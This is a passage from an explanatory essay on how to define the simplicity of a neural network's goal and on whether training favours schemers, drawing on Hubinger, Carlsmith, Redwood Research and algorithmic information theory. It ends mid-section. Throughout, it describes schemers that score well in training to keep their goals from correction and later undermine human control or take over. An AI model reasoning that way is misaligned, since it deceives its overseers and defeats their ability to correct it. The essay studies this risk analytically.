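# How to define the simplicity of a neural network's goal: representing a goal versus repurposing a concept to serve as one

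## The argument that depends on how simple a goal is

In AI safety, the simplicity argument concerns which goals a neural network will have after training. Networks with very different goals can behave identically during training. If training favours the simplest of these networks, and if the simplest goals are mostly unintended, then training will tend to produce networks with unintended goals. People who make the argument worry most about a network that performs well in training only as a means to gaining power later. Whether they are right to worry depends partly on what it means for a goal to be simple, and on whether a goal inside a network has a simplicity of its own.

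### What training leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models can have about a trillion. The network combines each input with the weights to produce intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. Outside training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are recomputed for each input. The network therefore stores lasting knowledge in its weights and what it computes about the current input in its activations.

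Developers usually set a network's weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The network attempts some examples, a formula scores its outputs, and SGD shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This cycle repeats many times. The score depends only on outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently.

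Hubinger (2022) illustrates the consequence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose developers train a network to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then show it the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by either colour or shape would have earned a perfect score in training, but in practice the network sorts by colour. The training data cannot explain that choice, so it must come from the training method's inductive biases, meaning whatever other than the data favours one solution over another.

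Sometimes better data removes the ambiguity. In a video game where the coin always lay at the edge of the screen, a network learned to head right instead of getting the coin, and developers can correct this by moving the coin. In adversarial training, developers systematically look for situations in which the wrong rule fails and add them to the training. But a network that understands it is in training, and has some ulterior reason to score well, will give the rewarded answer in the new situations too. Extra examples that it recognises as training therefore do not distinguish it from a network that has the goal its developers intended. The difference may show only after deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

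### The models under comparison

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sorts the candidates by what they want and why that earns them reward. In his usage, a network wants something if it uses its own model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective. He assumes, without arguing for it, that the networks in question do this. The table applies his four classes to a training process that rewards collecting gold coins. An "episode" is the period over which training puts pressure on the model to get results; training does not penalise a model for ignoring anything that happens later.

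| Class | What the model wants | Why it scores well | Nearest label in Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins on the episode, the specified goal | It aims at the very thing that training rewards | Internally or corrigibly aligned |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Gold objects of any kind | Coins were the only gold objects in training | None |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward in the current episode, for its own sake | Collecting coins brings reward | None, though "corrigibly aligned" can overlap |
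| Schemer | Something else, such as paperclips over the long run | It expects good performance now to bring power later | Deceptively aligned |

The models in the top two rows would behave differently in a room full of gold cupcakes, where the saint would keep looking for coins and the misgeneralized model would go for the cupcakes. The most common explanation for the schemer's good behaviour is that it expects SGD to alter its goal if it scores badly, so it performs well to keep that goal intact until it can act on it freely.

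Hubinger compares internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models using an analogy he credits to the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ, who represents the internally aligned model, follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther, the corrigibly aligned model, follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible requires. Blaise Pascal, the deceptively aligned model, follows it to avoid going to hell. The internally aligned model contains the specified goal directly, while the corrigibly aligned model contains a "pointer", a way of identifying that goal within what it knows about the world.

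Carlsmith drops the distinction between the first two labels because he cannot see what a direct representation would be, if not also a concept in the model's picture of the world. Hubinger concedes most of this in a reply that Carlsmith prints. He expects goals to be pointers nearly always, and keeps the internally aligned class mainly for teaching. He adds that a pointer to human approval is the most plausible form of reward-seeker, so he is really comparing a sycophant with a schemer. His scheme leaves out the misgeneralized class because he assumes adversarial training thorough enough that every surviving model fully understands what its developers want. That training would have eliminated a model that confused coins with gold in general.

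### Comparing the models by the length of their goals

Hubinger gives two arguments for expecting schemers. In the first, the final model depends heavily on the path training takes, and he asks which changes to a half-trained model would improve its performance fastest. Only the second argument relies on simplicity. In that one, similar training runs converge on much the same solution whatever happens early on. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards this second view of training but considered both plausible.

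Carlsmith uses "simplicity" to mean, roughly, how short the code would be for the algorithm that the weights carry out. He first compares the classes of models by counting their members. There is one way to be a copy of God, there are several ways to point at a Bible, and there are endlessly many things that a Pascal might care about. The larger the class, the fewer bits (yes-or-no choices) it takes to pick out some member of it. He warns that this is not a claim about any single schemer, since a class can be large without its members having short algorithms.

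The more concrete version takes a model apart. Hubinger supposes that it consists of a world model, which holds its knowledge of how things are; an optimization procedure, which finds ways of achieving a goal given that knowledge; and the goal itself. Writing C for complexity in bits:

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(goal)

To do well in a demanding training process, every candidate has to understand the world and be good at getting things done. Hubinger therefore treats them all as having essentially the same world model and optimization procedure, so any difference in their total complexity comes from the goal.

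He then takes the simplest goal available in each class, reasoning that a preference for simplicity puts much of its weight on the simplest members. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole specified goal, with all its complexity. A corrigibly aligned model needs only the simplest pointer that always leads to the right thing, which can be simpler than the goal itself but still adds some complexity. For example, a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a very short rule, but the rule fails if a human was present at the hatching, and a rule that also works in such cases takes more specifying. A schemer needs only the simplest thing one could care about over the long term, such as paperclips or stamps.

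Suppose the specified goal takes *g* bits to describe and the simplest long-term goal takes *s*. The schemer is then simpler than the internally aligned model by *g* − *s* bits. If the developers start training for a subtler goal, *g* rises but *s* stays the same, because a simple long-term goal such as making paperclips is no harder to describe than before. The schemer must therefore be simpler if the specified goal is complicated enough. Hubinger thinks the same holds against the corrigibly aligned model, since the pointer it needs also grows with the complexity of the goal it points to.

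So the argument is strong only when the specified goal is complicated. Carlsmith points out that a training process might reward something as simple as collecting coins, rather than the "human values" people often have in mind. He also cites later work in which Hubinger and colleagues judged that minimising next-token prediction error, the objective in the first stage of training a language model, is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. In that case *g* − *s* is close to zero.

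Reward-seekers are a harder case for the argument, because a desire for reward need not get more complex as the rewarded task gets subtler. When an audience member suggested that the reward signal might be easy to point at, Hubinger agreed that it might be, but he thought a model was unlikely to care about reward literally. "The reward" could mean the output of a mathematical function or the contents of certain transistors, and such things are usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes nearly the opposite view. It treats reward-seeking as a simple goal that applies in every context, like a schemer's, and adds that a reward-seeker doesn't need to reason from a long-term goal to good performance today. If that is right, the schemer's goal may be simpler than the saint's without giving the schemer a clear advantage over the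 reward-seeker.

### What the schemer computes instead of storing

A member of Hubinger's audience objected that a schemer should be the more complex model, because it has its own goal and must also know what the training process rewards.

Hubinger's answer relies on the difference between weights and activations. The schemer's weights encode a short goal, along with the world model and optimization procedure that every candidate has anyway. When an input arrives, the schemer works out what training would reward and then does it. That conclusion exists in the activations while the network processes the input, so the weights don't have to contain it as a goal. On this account, scheming adds computation but doesn't lengthen the algorithm.

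The answer depends on the assumption that the candidates already share all the machinery they need. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer reasons about why reward is useful to it and about when to stop cooperating, and that reasoning could take up parameters that other models do not use. *Fitness-Seekers* raises a related concern about whether the machinery would last. A schemer must compute that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal, and if that condition never makes a difference in training, the circuitry for it may degrade and leave a plain reward-seeker. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* attributes the problem to how people have used the word "simplicity", which in past discussions has usually meant the simplicity of the goal in isolation, not of the entire configuration of weights involved in pursuing it.

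Hubinger offered the three-part picture as something concrete to analyse. He doubted that real models would look like it and expected the truth to be messy, but he hoped the conclusion would still apply. Whether it does depends on how far a goal can be separated from the rest of a network.

### Speed counts the other way

Hubinger considers two inductive biases, simplicity and speed, because he thinks they are the two that researchers understand well enough to analyse, though he says there are others. A bias towards speed favours the saint over the schemer. A saint that wants coins can pursue them directly, while a schemer that wants paperclips must first reason that getting coins now will help it get paperclips later, and must do so within the computation the network allows.

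He did not think this would help. Developers build bigger models because extra computation improves results, and he cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models able to fit the training data exactly did worst on new text. He takes this as evidence that a strong preference for speed generalises badly. That reading is open to question, because the experiment varied model size, and a smaller model uses fewer parameters as well as less computation. If simplicity is defined by counting parameters, the same result would seem to suggest that a strong preference for simplicity generalises badly too.

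Carlsmith gives speed more weight. He splits the schemer's extra work into deciding to play along, checking whether the moment to escape or take over has come, and (for some schemers) quietly undermining human control in the meantime. Deciding may be easy, but checking looks harder, especially if developers keep setting traps. For a rough comparison, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He compares this with a deliberately generous estimate of what a schemer saves by having a simpler goal, which is one millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, or 0.0001%.

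The first share is a thousand times the second, but they are shares of different resources, and the calculation doesn't show how much reward a model loses with a given fraction of either. Carlsmith calls the calculation a toy. It may not apply to a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or to one with a memory, which could decide once to play along and not reconsider. The estimate does show how small the benefit from a simpler goal could be. Hubinger gave no figure for the overall pull towards scheming. He said that 10 bits would be manageable and 10,000 would be much worse, and that nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

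### Carlsmith's verdict and the premises it leaves open

Carlsmith concluded that, other things equal, schemers can probably have simpler goals than the other classes of model, but that the difference may be very small once every model has a good world model. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. Simplicity contributes little to that estimate, which depends much more on the variety of goals that could lead to scheming.

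His doubts about the simplicity argument go beyond the size of the effect. Its proponents often don't make clear which notion of simplicity they mean. It is also unclear whether and how SGD selects for simplicity. A simpler algorithm might free parameters that can then be used to earn more reward, which is the version he finds most convincing, or SGD might favour simple solutions even when they earn nothing extra. He is also unsure how to think about simplicity when the network already has the relevant concept and training only has to repurpose it as a goal.

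Later evidence has not settled the matter. According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers have so far studied scheming through "model organisms", models built to show the behaviour, and how a model is built can limit what researchers learn from it. Hubinger himself has since written, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations, which is closer to the reward-seeker than to the schemer. None of this refutes an argument about more capable systems. To choose between motivations that would earn equal reward, *The behavioral selection model* still relies on considerations such as simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals.

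For the simplicity argument to succeed, all of the following have to be true:

1. Some definite measure of simplicity applies to the algorithm inside a network, and the choice of measure does not decide the result by itself.
2. Among networks that score equally well, SGD favours those that are simple by that measure.
3. The measure corresponds to something in the trained weights, since SGD adjusts weights and not the code in which a person might rewrite the algorithm.
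4. A goal is separate enough from the rest of a network that two networks could differ in their goals and in little else.
5. When a network already has the concepts of honesty, reward and paperclips, making one of them its goal takes less than making another its goal, and the cheapest choices are ones that lead to scheming.
6. The resulting difference is large enough to outweigh the cost in speed, the influence of the route that training took, and any other bias of SGD.

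## What "simple" can mean

Hubinger said that whether a network sorts by colour or by shape depends on which rule is "simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement". Simplicity and ease of implementation are different properties, and how simple a rule is depends on the terms used to write it. In a programming language with built-in commands for detecting colours and shapes, each rule takes one line. In a language that works on raw pixels, the colour rule is much shorter, because it only has to compare red values with blue ones, whereas the shape rule needs code for finding edges and corners. Goals have the same problem, so nobody can say that paperclips are a simpler goal than honesty without a way of measuring simplicity.

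### The length of the shortest program

The best-known measure comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. It applies to strings, which are sequences of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U output x and stop:

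K_U(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x

A universal machine can imitate any other computer if its program begins with suitable instructions. A computer that runs Python and has unlimited memory would be an example.

A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a short program with a loop can print it. The results of two million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because any program that prints them must be about as long as the string itself. Probability alone doesn't separate the two, since a fair coin is equally likely to produce either one. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of sending someone the first ten billion digits of pi. All ten digits appear about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits, while a program containing a formula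 for pi needs very few.

Most strings allow no such saving. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself. When c is 10, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

Applying this to a goal requires writing the goal as a string, such as code that scores possible outcomes, and choosing the machine.

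### Why the choice of language matters

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c(U,V) such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c(U,V) for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U imitate V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program that outputs x on U. This program is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so the constant need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

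People who discuss algorithmic complexity often ignore the choice of language because it "only adds a constant". Carlsmith is not sure when such constants matter, and he mentions the argument about scheming as a case where they might. A small example shows that they can reverse the result. Suppose that on machine U goal A costs 100 bits and goal B costs 120. Now define a machine V with a built-in command for B:

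- If the program is the single bit 0, V outputs B.
- If the program begins with 1, V skips that bit and runs the rest exactly as U would.

V is still universal, because it can run any program for U at the price of one extra bit.

| String | Cost on U | Cost on V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 100 bits | 101 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal B | 120 bits | 1 bit | 119 bits |
| Any other string | n bits | n + 1 bits | 1 bit |

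Goal A was simpler by 20 bits, and now B is simpler by 100. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which allows a string's complexity to differ between two universal machines by up to a constant. For this pair of machines, the smallest such constant is 119 bits. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, state that whenever one string is simpler than another on some universal machine, one can construct another universal machine that reverses their order. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, uses the same kind of machine on a string of a million random bits. If coin flips determine the program, an ordinary machine outputs that string with a probability of around 2^(-1,000,000), while the rigged machine outputs it with a probability of more than a half.

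Changing the language can lengthen one goal's shortest description by up to c bits and shorten the other's by up to c bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the simpler goal stays simpler only if the gap between them is more than 2c. For a gap of 20 bits, c would have to be under 10 bits, which is barely more than one typed character. An interpreter between two real programming languages takes far more than that.

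According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from "reasonable" universal machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If he was right, the larger of Hubinger's two figures, an advantage of 10,000 bits, would probably survive a switch from one reasonable language to another, while the smaller, 10 bits, would depend on the language.

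The constant can matter even for a large network, although the algorithm inside it is far longer than the constant. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for two fixed machines, the complexity per bit of a growing sequence converges to the same value. For one particular sequence, however, the difference between its complexities on two machines "can be literally anything", depending on which machines one picks. The simplicity argument relies on a difference between two long algorithms, and that difference may be short. If each extra bit halves a model's chance of emerging from training, then 20 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million, however long the algorithms are. Conditional complexity, which gives the machine some other string without counting its length, depends on a constant of the same kind.

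### What anyone can actually calculate

Even in a fixed language, no program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard proves this with a formal version of Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that twenty syllables cannot describe". That phrase seems to describe the number in fewer than twenty syllables.

No program can compute K. Suppose one existed. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute K for each one, and output the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. The second program would consist of the first program, a few extra instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to encode. If it were 5,000 bits long in total, then a 5,000-bit program would output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. If the first program were too long for this to work, we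 could replace a million with a larger number, because the space needed to write a number grows much more slowly than the number does.

The practical obstacle to computing K(x) is that some programs never stop. One can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest that has output x so far. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes that this gives upper bounds on K(x) that improve over time. But a shorter program might still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish. Carlsmith has heard that one can approximate Kolmogorov complexity and wonders how that gets around this problem. It doesn't, because there is no general way to tell how far the approximation is from the true value.

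The obvious way to prove that a schemer is simpler than a saint is to find an upper bound on the schemer's complexity and a higher lower bound on the saint's. Lower bounds are much harder to get. By a theorem of Chaitin's that Bédard presents, every consistent system of axioms has some limit k such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string has a complexity above k. This limit is roughly the length of a program that lists all the system's theorems. The algorithm in a large network is probably far more complex than k.

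Researchers who need actual numbers usually use file compression. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) explains that a losslessly compressed file, together with the instructions for decompressing it, is a program that produces the original. That program's length is therefore an upper bound on the original's complexity. Lempel-Ziv compression, a common choice, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier occurrences. It works well on repetitive strings but saves very little on the digits of pi beyond what the digit frequencies alone allow, even though a short program can print them.

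*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) adds that short strings are hard to compress and their measured complexity is unstable. A 100-bit goal is as long as a dozen typed characters, so compressing descriptions of goals would not show which is simpler. In experiments on whether training favours simple functions, researchers instead apply Lempel-Ziv compression to a table of a network's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs then get the same score, even if they have different goals.

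Sterkenburg also objects to treating such a measure as a stand-in for one universal kind of simplicity. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of universal machine and running-time limit. He thinks that finding a network's bias toward outputs that compress well is interesting in its own right, and that the next step is to ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

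### Whether simplicity is objective

If some languages were objectively better than others, machines like V would not be much of a worry. Carlsmith defines "simplicity realism" as the view that simplicity is an objective property, independent of any language, and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He suspects that people often assume this without saying so.

The example above gives realism some support. V seems rigged because it can imitate U with one extra bit, while U needs a full description of goal B to imitate V. Müller tried to turn this asymmetry into a measure that does not depend on the machine. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, then repeating the process with whichever machine it then imitates. If this random walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, unnatural machines would get a small share, because others would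 seldom imitate them. One could then average a string's probability over all machines, weighted by those shares.

Müller proved that the walk never settles when it includes every machine. It does settle for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. He argues that other attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must also fail, because one can always rename the strings. For example, swapping any universal machine's outputs for "paperclips" and "honesty" produces another universal machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the original names.

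There is also some experimental evidence for realism. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines of a certain small size and 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. They counted how often each short string appeared in the output, on the theory that simpler strings should appear more often. For three-bit strings, these two very different kinds of simple computer produced similar rankings. The rankings matched perfectly once Delahaye and Zenil grouped each string with its mirror image and the string made by swapping its 0s and 1s.

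This is encouraging but weak evidence. Eight strings of three bits form only three such groups, and two random rankings of three groups agree one time in six. Delahaye and Zenil mention a second example with strings of four bits, but even those are much shorter than descriptions of goals.

Carlsmith's impression is that different measures of simplicity often give similar results, but he doesn't assume realism, because their agreement could have many explanations. For example, people may have designed most programming languages for similar purposes and given them similar built-in commands. Calling a language natural because it is simple to describe would also be circular, since describing it requires a language. Without realism, Carlsmith says, it becomes more important to specify which sense of "simple" one means.

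Realism would still leave open how neural networks represent things. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that describing functions by a set of parameters is a choice of encoding, and that there is no more reason to consider it the right one than any other. A network's architecture therefore acts like a programming language, which may be quite unlike Python. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes one symbol in Python but is hard for a network to learn. Networks can learn to recognise a cat, but nobody has written a short program that does it from scratch.

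For the simplicity argument, the relevant language is the one in which SGD in effect encodes goals. Unexpected goals may be simple in that language. For example, a network trained to be helpful might have something close to a built-in command for helpfulness, as V has for goal B.

### Writing the network's algorithm as code

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code for a network's algorithm, a measure Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language in the same way. But Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a certain result, whereas re-writing simplicity depends on the method the network actually uses.

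Suppose one network has memorised the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and another adds them digit by digit and carries the one. They compute the same function on those inputs, so the shortest program for it is the same for both. But a faithful re-write of the first network is a table with 10,000 entries, while a faithful re-write of the second is a few lines of code. This difference makes re-writing simplicity relevant to the argument, because a measure based only on behaviour in training could not distinguish a saint from a schemer.

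The re-written code has to describe the network at a useful level of abstraction, and Carlsmith notes the usual assumption that it will not merely reproduce the network. If the network has no simpler description, the shortest faithful program may be little more than a list of its weights. A saint and a schemer with a trillion 16-bit weights each would then both have programs about 16 trillion bits long, so the measure would not favour either.

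Code length also ignores running time, which is why Hubinger could treat a schemer's extra reasoning as adding no complexity. In Python, a loop that repeats a step ten times is hardly longer than the step itself. In a typical network, each layer has its own weights, so repeating a step ten times while processing one input may require ten copies of the weights that perform it. A model that stores a short goal and works out the rest could therefore have shorter code but need more weights. If so, whether the schemer or the saint counts as simpler could depend on which measure is used.

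SGD adjusts weights, not Python code, so Carlsmith expects re-writing simplicity to matter in training only to the extent that it correlates with using fewer parameters.

### Counting the network's own parameters

Parameter simplicity treats an algorithm as simpler if the network uses fewer of its parameters to encode it. Carlsmith admits that this is hazier than re-writing simplicity, but he often prefers it because it involves less theory and concerns a resource that SGD actually has to work with. He also observes that Hubinger does not always distinguish the two clearly. He calls how to measure parameter simplicity "a different question", and simply counting parameters is inadequate for several reasons.

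A single weight can contribute to many functions. Suppose that pursuing a goal involves 1,000 weights, but 900 of them also help the network understand what people say about that goal. Counting every weight the goal uses gives it a complexity of 1,000, while counting only the weights it adds gives 100. With the first method, the totals for all the network's functions can add up to more weights than the network has. A function that shares all its weights with others has a complexity of zero under the second method. The two methods can also rank goals differently, because a goal that uses more weights in total may add fewer new ones.

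Many settings of the weights also give exactly the same function. In a basic network, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections does not change the output. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements, which is more than 10¹⁵⁷. These arrangements all use the same number of weights, but other equivalent settings use different numbers. For example, a network might do a job with a few large weights or do the same job with many small ones.

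One could define a function's complexity as the smallest number of weights a network needs to compute it. Finding that number would require searching through an enormous number of weight settings, and the number might have little to do with the solution SGD found. Counting the weights a particular network uses avoids the search, but then two networks that compute the same function can differ in simplicity.

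Finally, counting parameters is different from counting bits. Carlsmith allots one parameter per bit in one of his estimates, but a weight stored in 16 bits can hold up to 16 bits of information. It can hold much less if the network would work equally well with a less precise value.

Sterkenburg and colleagues cite an extreme case, the family of curves sin(αx). It has only one parameter, α, so by a count of parameters it is about as simple as possible. Yet for any n, there are n points such that, whichever of them we choose, some value of α makes the curve positive at those and negative at the rest. There are 2ⁿ such patterns, so α needs at least n bits to specify one, and the complexity is in its digits.

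Simplicity can be measured without counting parameters. The local learning coefficient reflects how precisely a network has to set its weights, and prequential coding measures how many bits it takes to transmit the training data to a network that learns as the data arrive.

### Using "simple" to mean "probable"

Some people call a hypothesis simple to mean that it was likely to begin with. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. In his example, one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, and all are equally suspect. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable and takes more bits. The first hypothesis is simpler in this sense only because it is more probable.

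This usage rests on a real connection between probability and description length. Bédard illustrates it with a race between eight horses. To report the winners of many races in as few bits as possible, one should give the favourite the shortest code. The best length for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a horse that wins half the time gets a one-bit code and a horse that wins one race in 64 gets a six-bit code. Any set of probabilities produces code lengths in this way, and any workable set of code lengths corresponds to probabilities that add up to at most one.

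Sterkenburg argues that any method of prediction, even one with very strange preferences, corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so one can always see it as biased towards simplicity. If 90% of training runs produced schemers, a code based on those frequencies would use about 0.15 bits for "schemer" and 3.3 bits for "anything else". One could then say that training produces schemers because they are simple, but this would only repeat that it produces them often. To support a prediction about scheming, a measure of simplicity has to be defined independently of that prediction.

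The claim that shorter programs are more probable can be trivial too. No more than 1,000 programs can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, or the total would exceed one. A similar limit applies to any smaller probability. So any distribution over infinitely many programs must make all sufficiently long ones very improbable. Carlsmith gives this result as an example of a principle that sounds substantive but holds automatically. The result doesn't show whether a 100-bit goal is more likely than a 120-bit one, because a distribution can favour longer programs over any finite range of lengths.

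Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive principle that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure are more likely to be true. Carlsmith doubts that the usual justification for it extends to goals. If patterns in the world tend to be simple, a learner that prefers simple patterns will make better predictions. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a network to discover, so a preference for simple goals would not help in the same way.

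Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related complaint about explanations of why large networks do well on new data. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning how few patterns the class can fit. Newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They think the word "simplicity" makes an unargued assumption look like a familiar principle. Someone who moves from "networks favour simple functions" to "networks favour simple goals" risks making the same mistake.

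### The work of reaching a set of goals

In a footnote, Carlsmith describes another notion, which he calls selection simplicity. A set of possibilities is simpler in this sense if it takes less work to get into it from the full range of possibilities. In his example, getting all the molecules of a gas into one corner of a box takes more work than letting them spread out evenly, so the even spread is simpler. He suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean something like this, and think it takes SGD less work to reach some goal that leads to scheming than to reach one that doesn't.

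Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely possible goals, of which 512 lead to scheming and one is the specified goal. Picking out any single goal takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Picking out the set of goals that lead to scheming takes one bit. That set is therefore 9 bits simpler than the specified goal, although no goal in it is simpler than the specified one.

The advantage in this example comes entirely from the number of goals of each kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that in statistics, too, a class of models can be simple even though every model in it is complex. As Carlsmith says, calling such an advantage simplicity restates the counting argument, or the argument that a schemer's goal is likely to be the nearest one that SGD can reach. He thinks the counting argument is strongest when it doesn't appeal to simplicity.

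Selection simplicity also depends on how one counts goals. The schemers' share may grow if "paperclips" and "paperclips made of steel" count as separate goals, and may shrink if they count as one. If "work" means how far SGD has to move the weights, the result also depends on where training starts.

| Notion | What it measures | Relative to what | Can anyone compute it? | Could SGD respond to it? |
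|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Length of the shortest program that outputs a string | A universal machine, and a way of writing the goal as a string | No, though upper bounds are available | Not directly |
| Lempel-Ziv compression | Length of a string after compression | The compression method, and the choice of what to compress | Yes, but it misses many patterns and is unreliable for short strings | Not directly, though training might favour outputs that compress well |
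| Re-writing simplicity | Length of the code for the network's own algorithm | A programming language and a level of abstraction | No general method exists | Only if shorter code goes along with using fewer parameters |
| Parameter simplicity | Number of weights that the network uses for an algorithm | The architecture, and a rule for counting shared and equivalent weights | Only after someone settles on such a rule | Yes, if spare weights can earn more reward |
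| Trivial simplicity | Prior probability | A probability distribution | Yes, if the distribution is known | The question is empty, because "simple" just means "probable" |
| Selection simplicity | Work needed to land somewhere in a set of goals | The starting point, and a way of counting goals | Only with an agreed way of counting or measuring work | Yes, but this would not make any individual goal simple |

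## Whether training favours simple functions

The simplicity argument depends on SGD favouring simple networks over complex ones that do equally well in training. Carlsmith noted that this might happen because simplicity frees parameters that can be used to get more reward, or because SGD is biased towards simple functions regardless of that benefit. A method with such a bias would be much more likely to join a row of dots with a straight line than with an elaborate curve, even if both pass through every dot.

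The reward-based reason applies only where parameters are scarce, and many networks have more than they need. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, Zhang and others took a standard set of labelled images, replaced the labels with random ones, and found that ordinary networks could still learn almost all of them. Nothing connects a random label to its image, so the networks must have had enough parameters to memorise the labels. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new images. They could have memorised those labels too and then failed on new images, so something other than a shortage of parameters must have led training to the better solution.

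### Networks with random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a built-in preference for simple functions in untrained networks. To keep the task small enough to study closely, they used Boolean functions of seven variables, which assign 0 or 1 to each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

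Their main network had ten layers of 40 units each, enough to represent any of these rules. They set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. The prior probability of a rule f, written P(f), is the share of draws that produced it. They estimated the complexity of f by applying a Lempel-Ziv measure to its 128-bit string, as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed.

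Some simple rules came up very often in the 100 million draws, and a rule's probability, P(f), fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. If every rule were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same rule twice.

Earlier experimenters had also found this pattern but could not vary its strength much, so the networks might have succeeded because of some other property. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that each unit applies to its input. The strength of a tanh network's preference for simple rules depends on σ, the spread of its random weights. When σ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs produce similar activations in the later layers. As σ increases, the network moves into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer,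 and the preference for simple rules weakens.

They then trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every answer right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks on simple target rules, but both did badly on very complex ones. Over 1,000 runs, the rule that the σ = 1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network tended to learn rules more complex than the target.

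Mingard and colleagues estimate that the σ = 8 network still had a strong preference for simplicity, being about 10²⁵ times more likely to produce one of the simplest rules than an average one. This preference was too weak because the number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. For every rule of complexity 20 there are about 2⁸⁰ rules of complexity 100. If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, each of those complex rules is 2⁸⁰ times less likely, and the two effects cancel. The σ = 1 network came close to this, and was almost equally likely to produce a rule at any level of complexity. If P(f) were proportional to 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ, the complex rules in this example would together be 256 times as likely as the simple ones.

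This balance is a problem for Hubinger's decision to compare only the simplest goal in each class of models. If goals followed the same law as these rules, a 20-bit goal would be vastly more likely than any particular 100-bit goal, but all the 100-bit goals together would be about as likely as all the 20-bit ones. The simplest schemer would then account for only a small part of the probability that training produces a schemer.

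### From random weights to trained ones

An untrained network's preferences matter only if they survive training. Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what should happen if they do. For a training set S,

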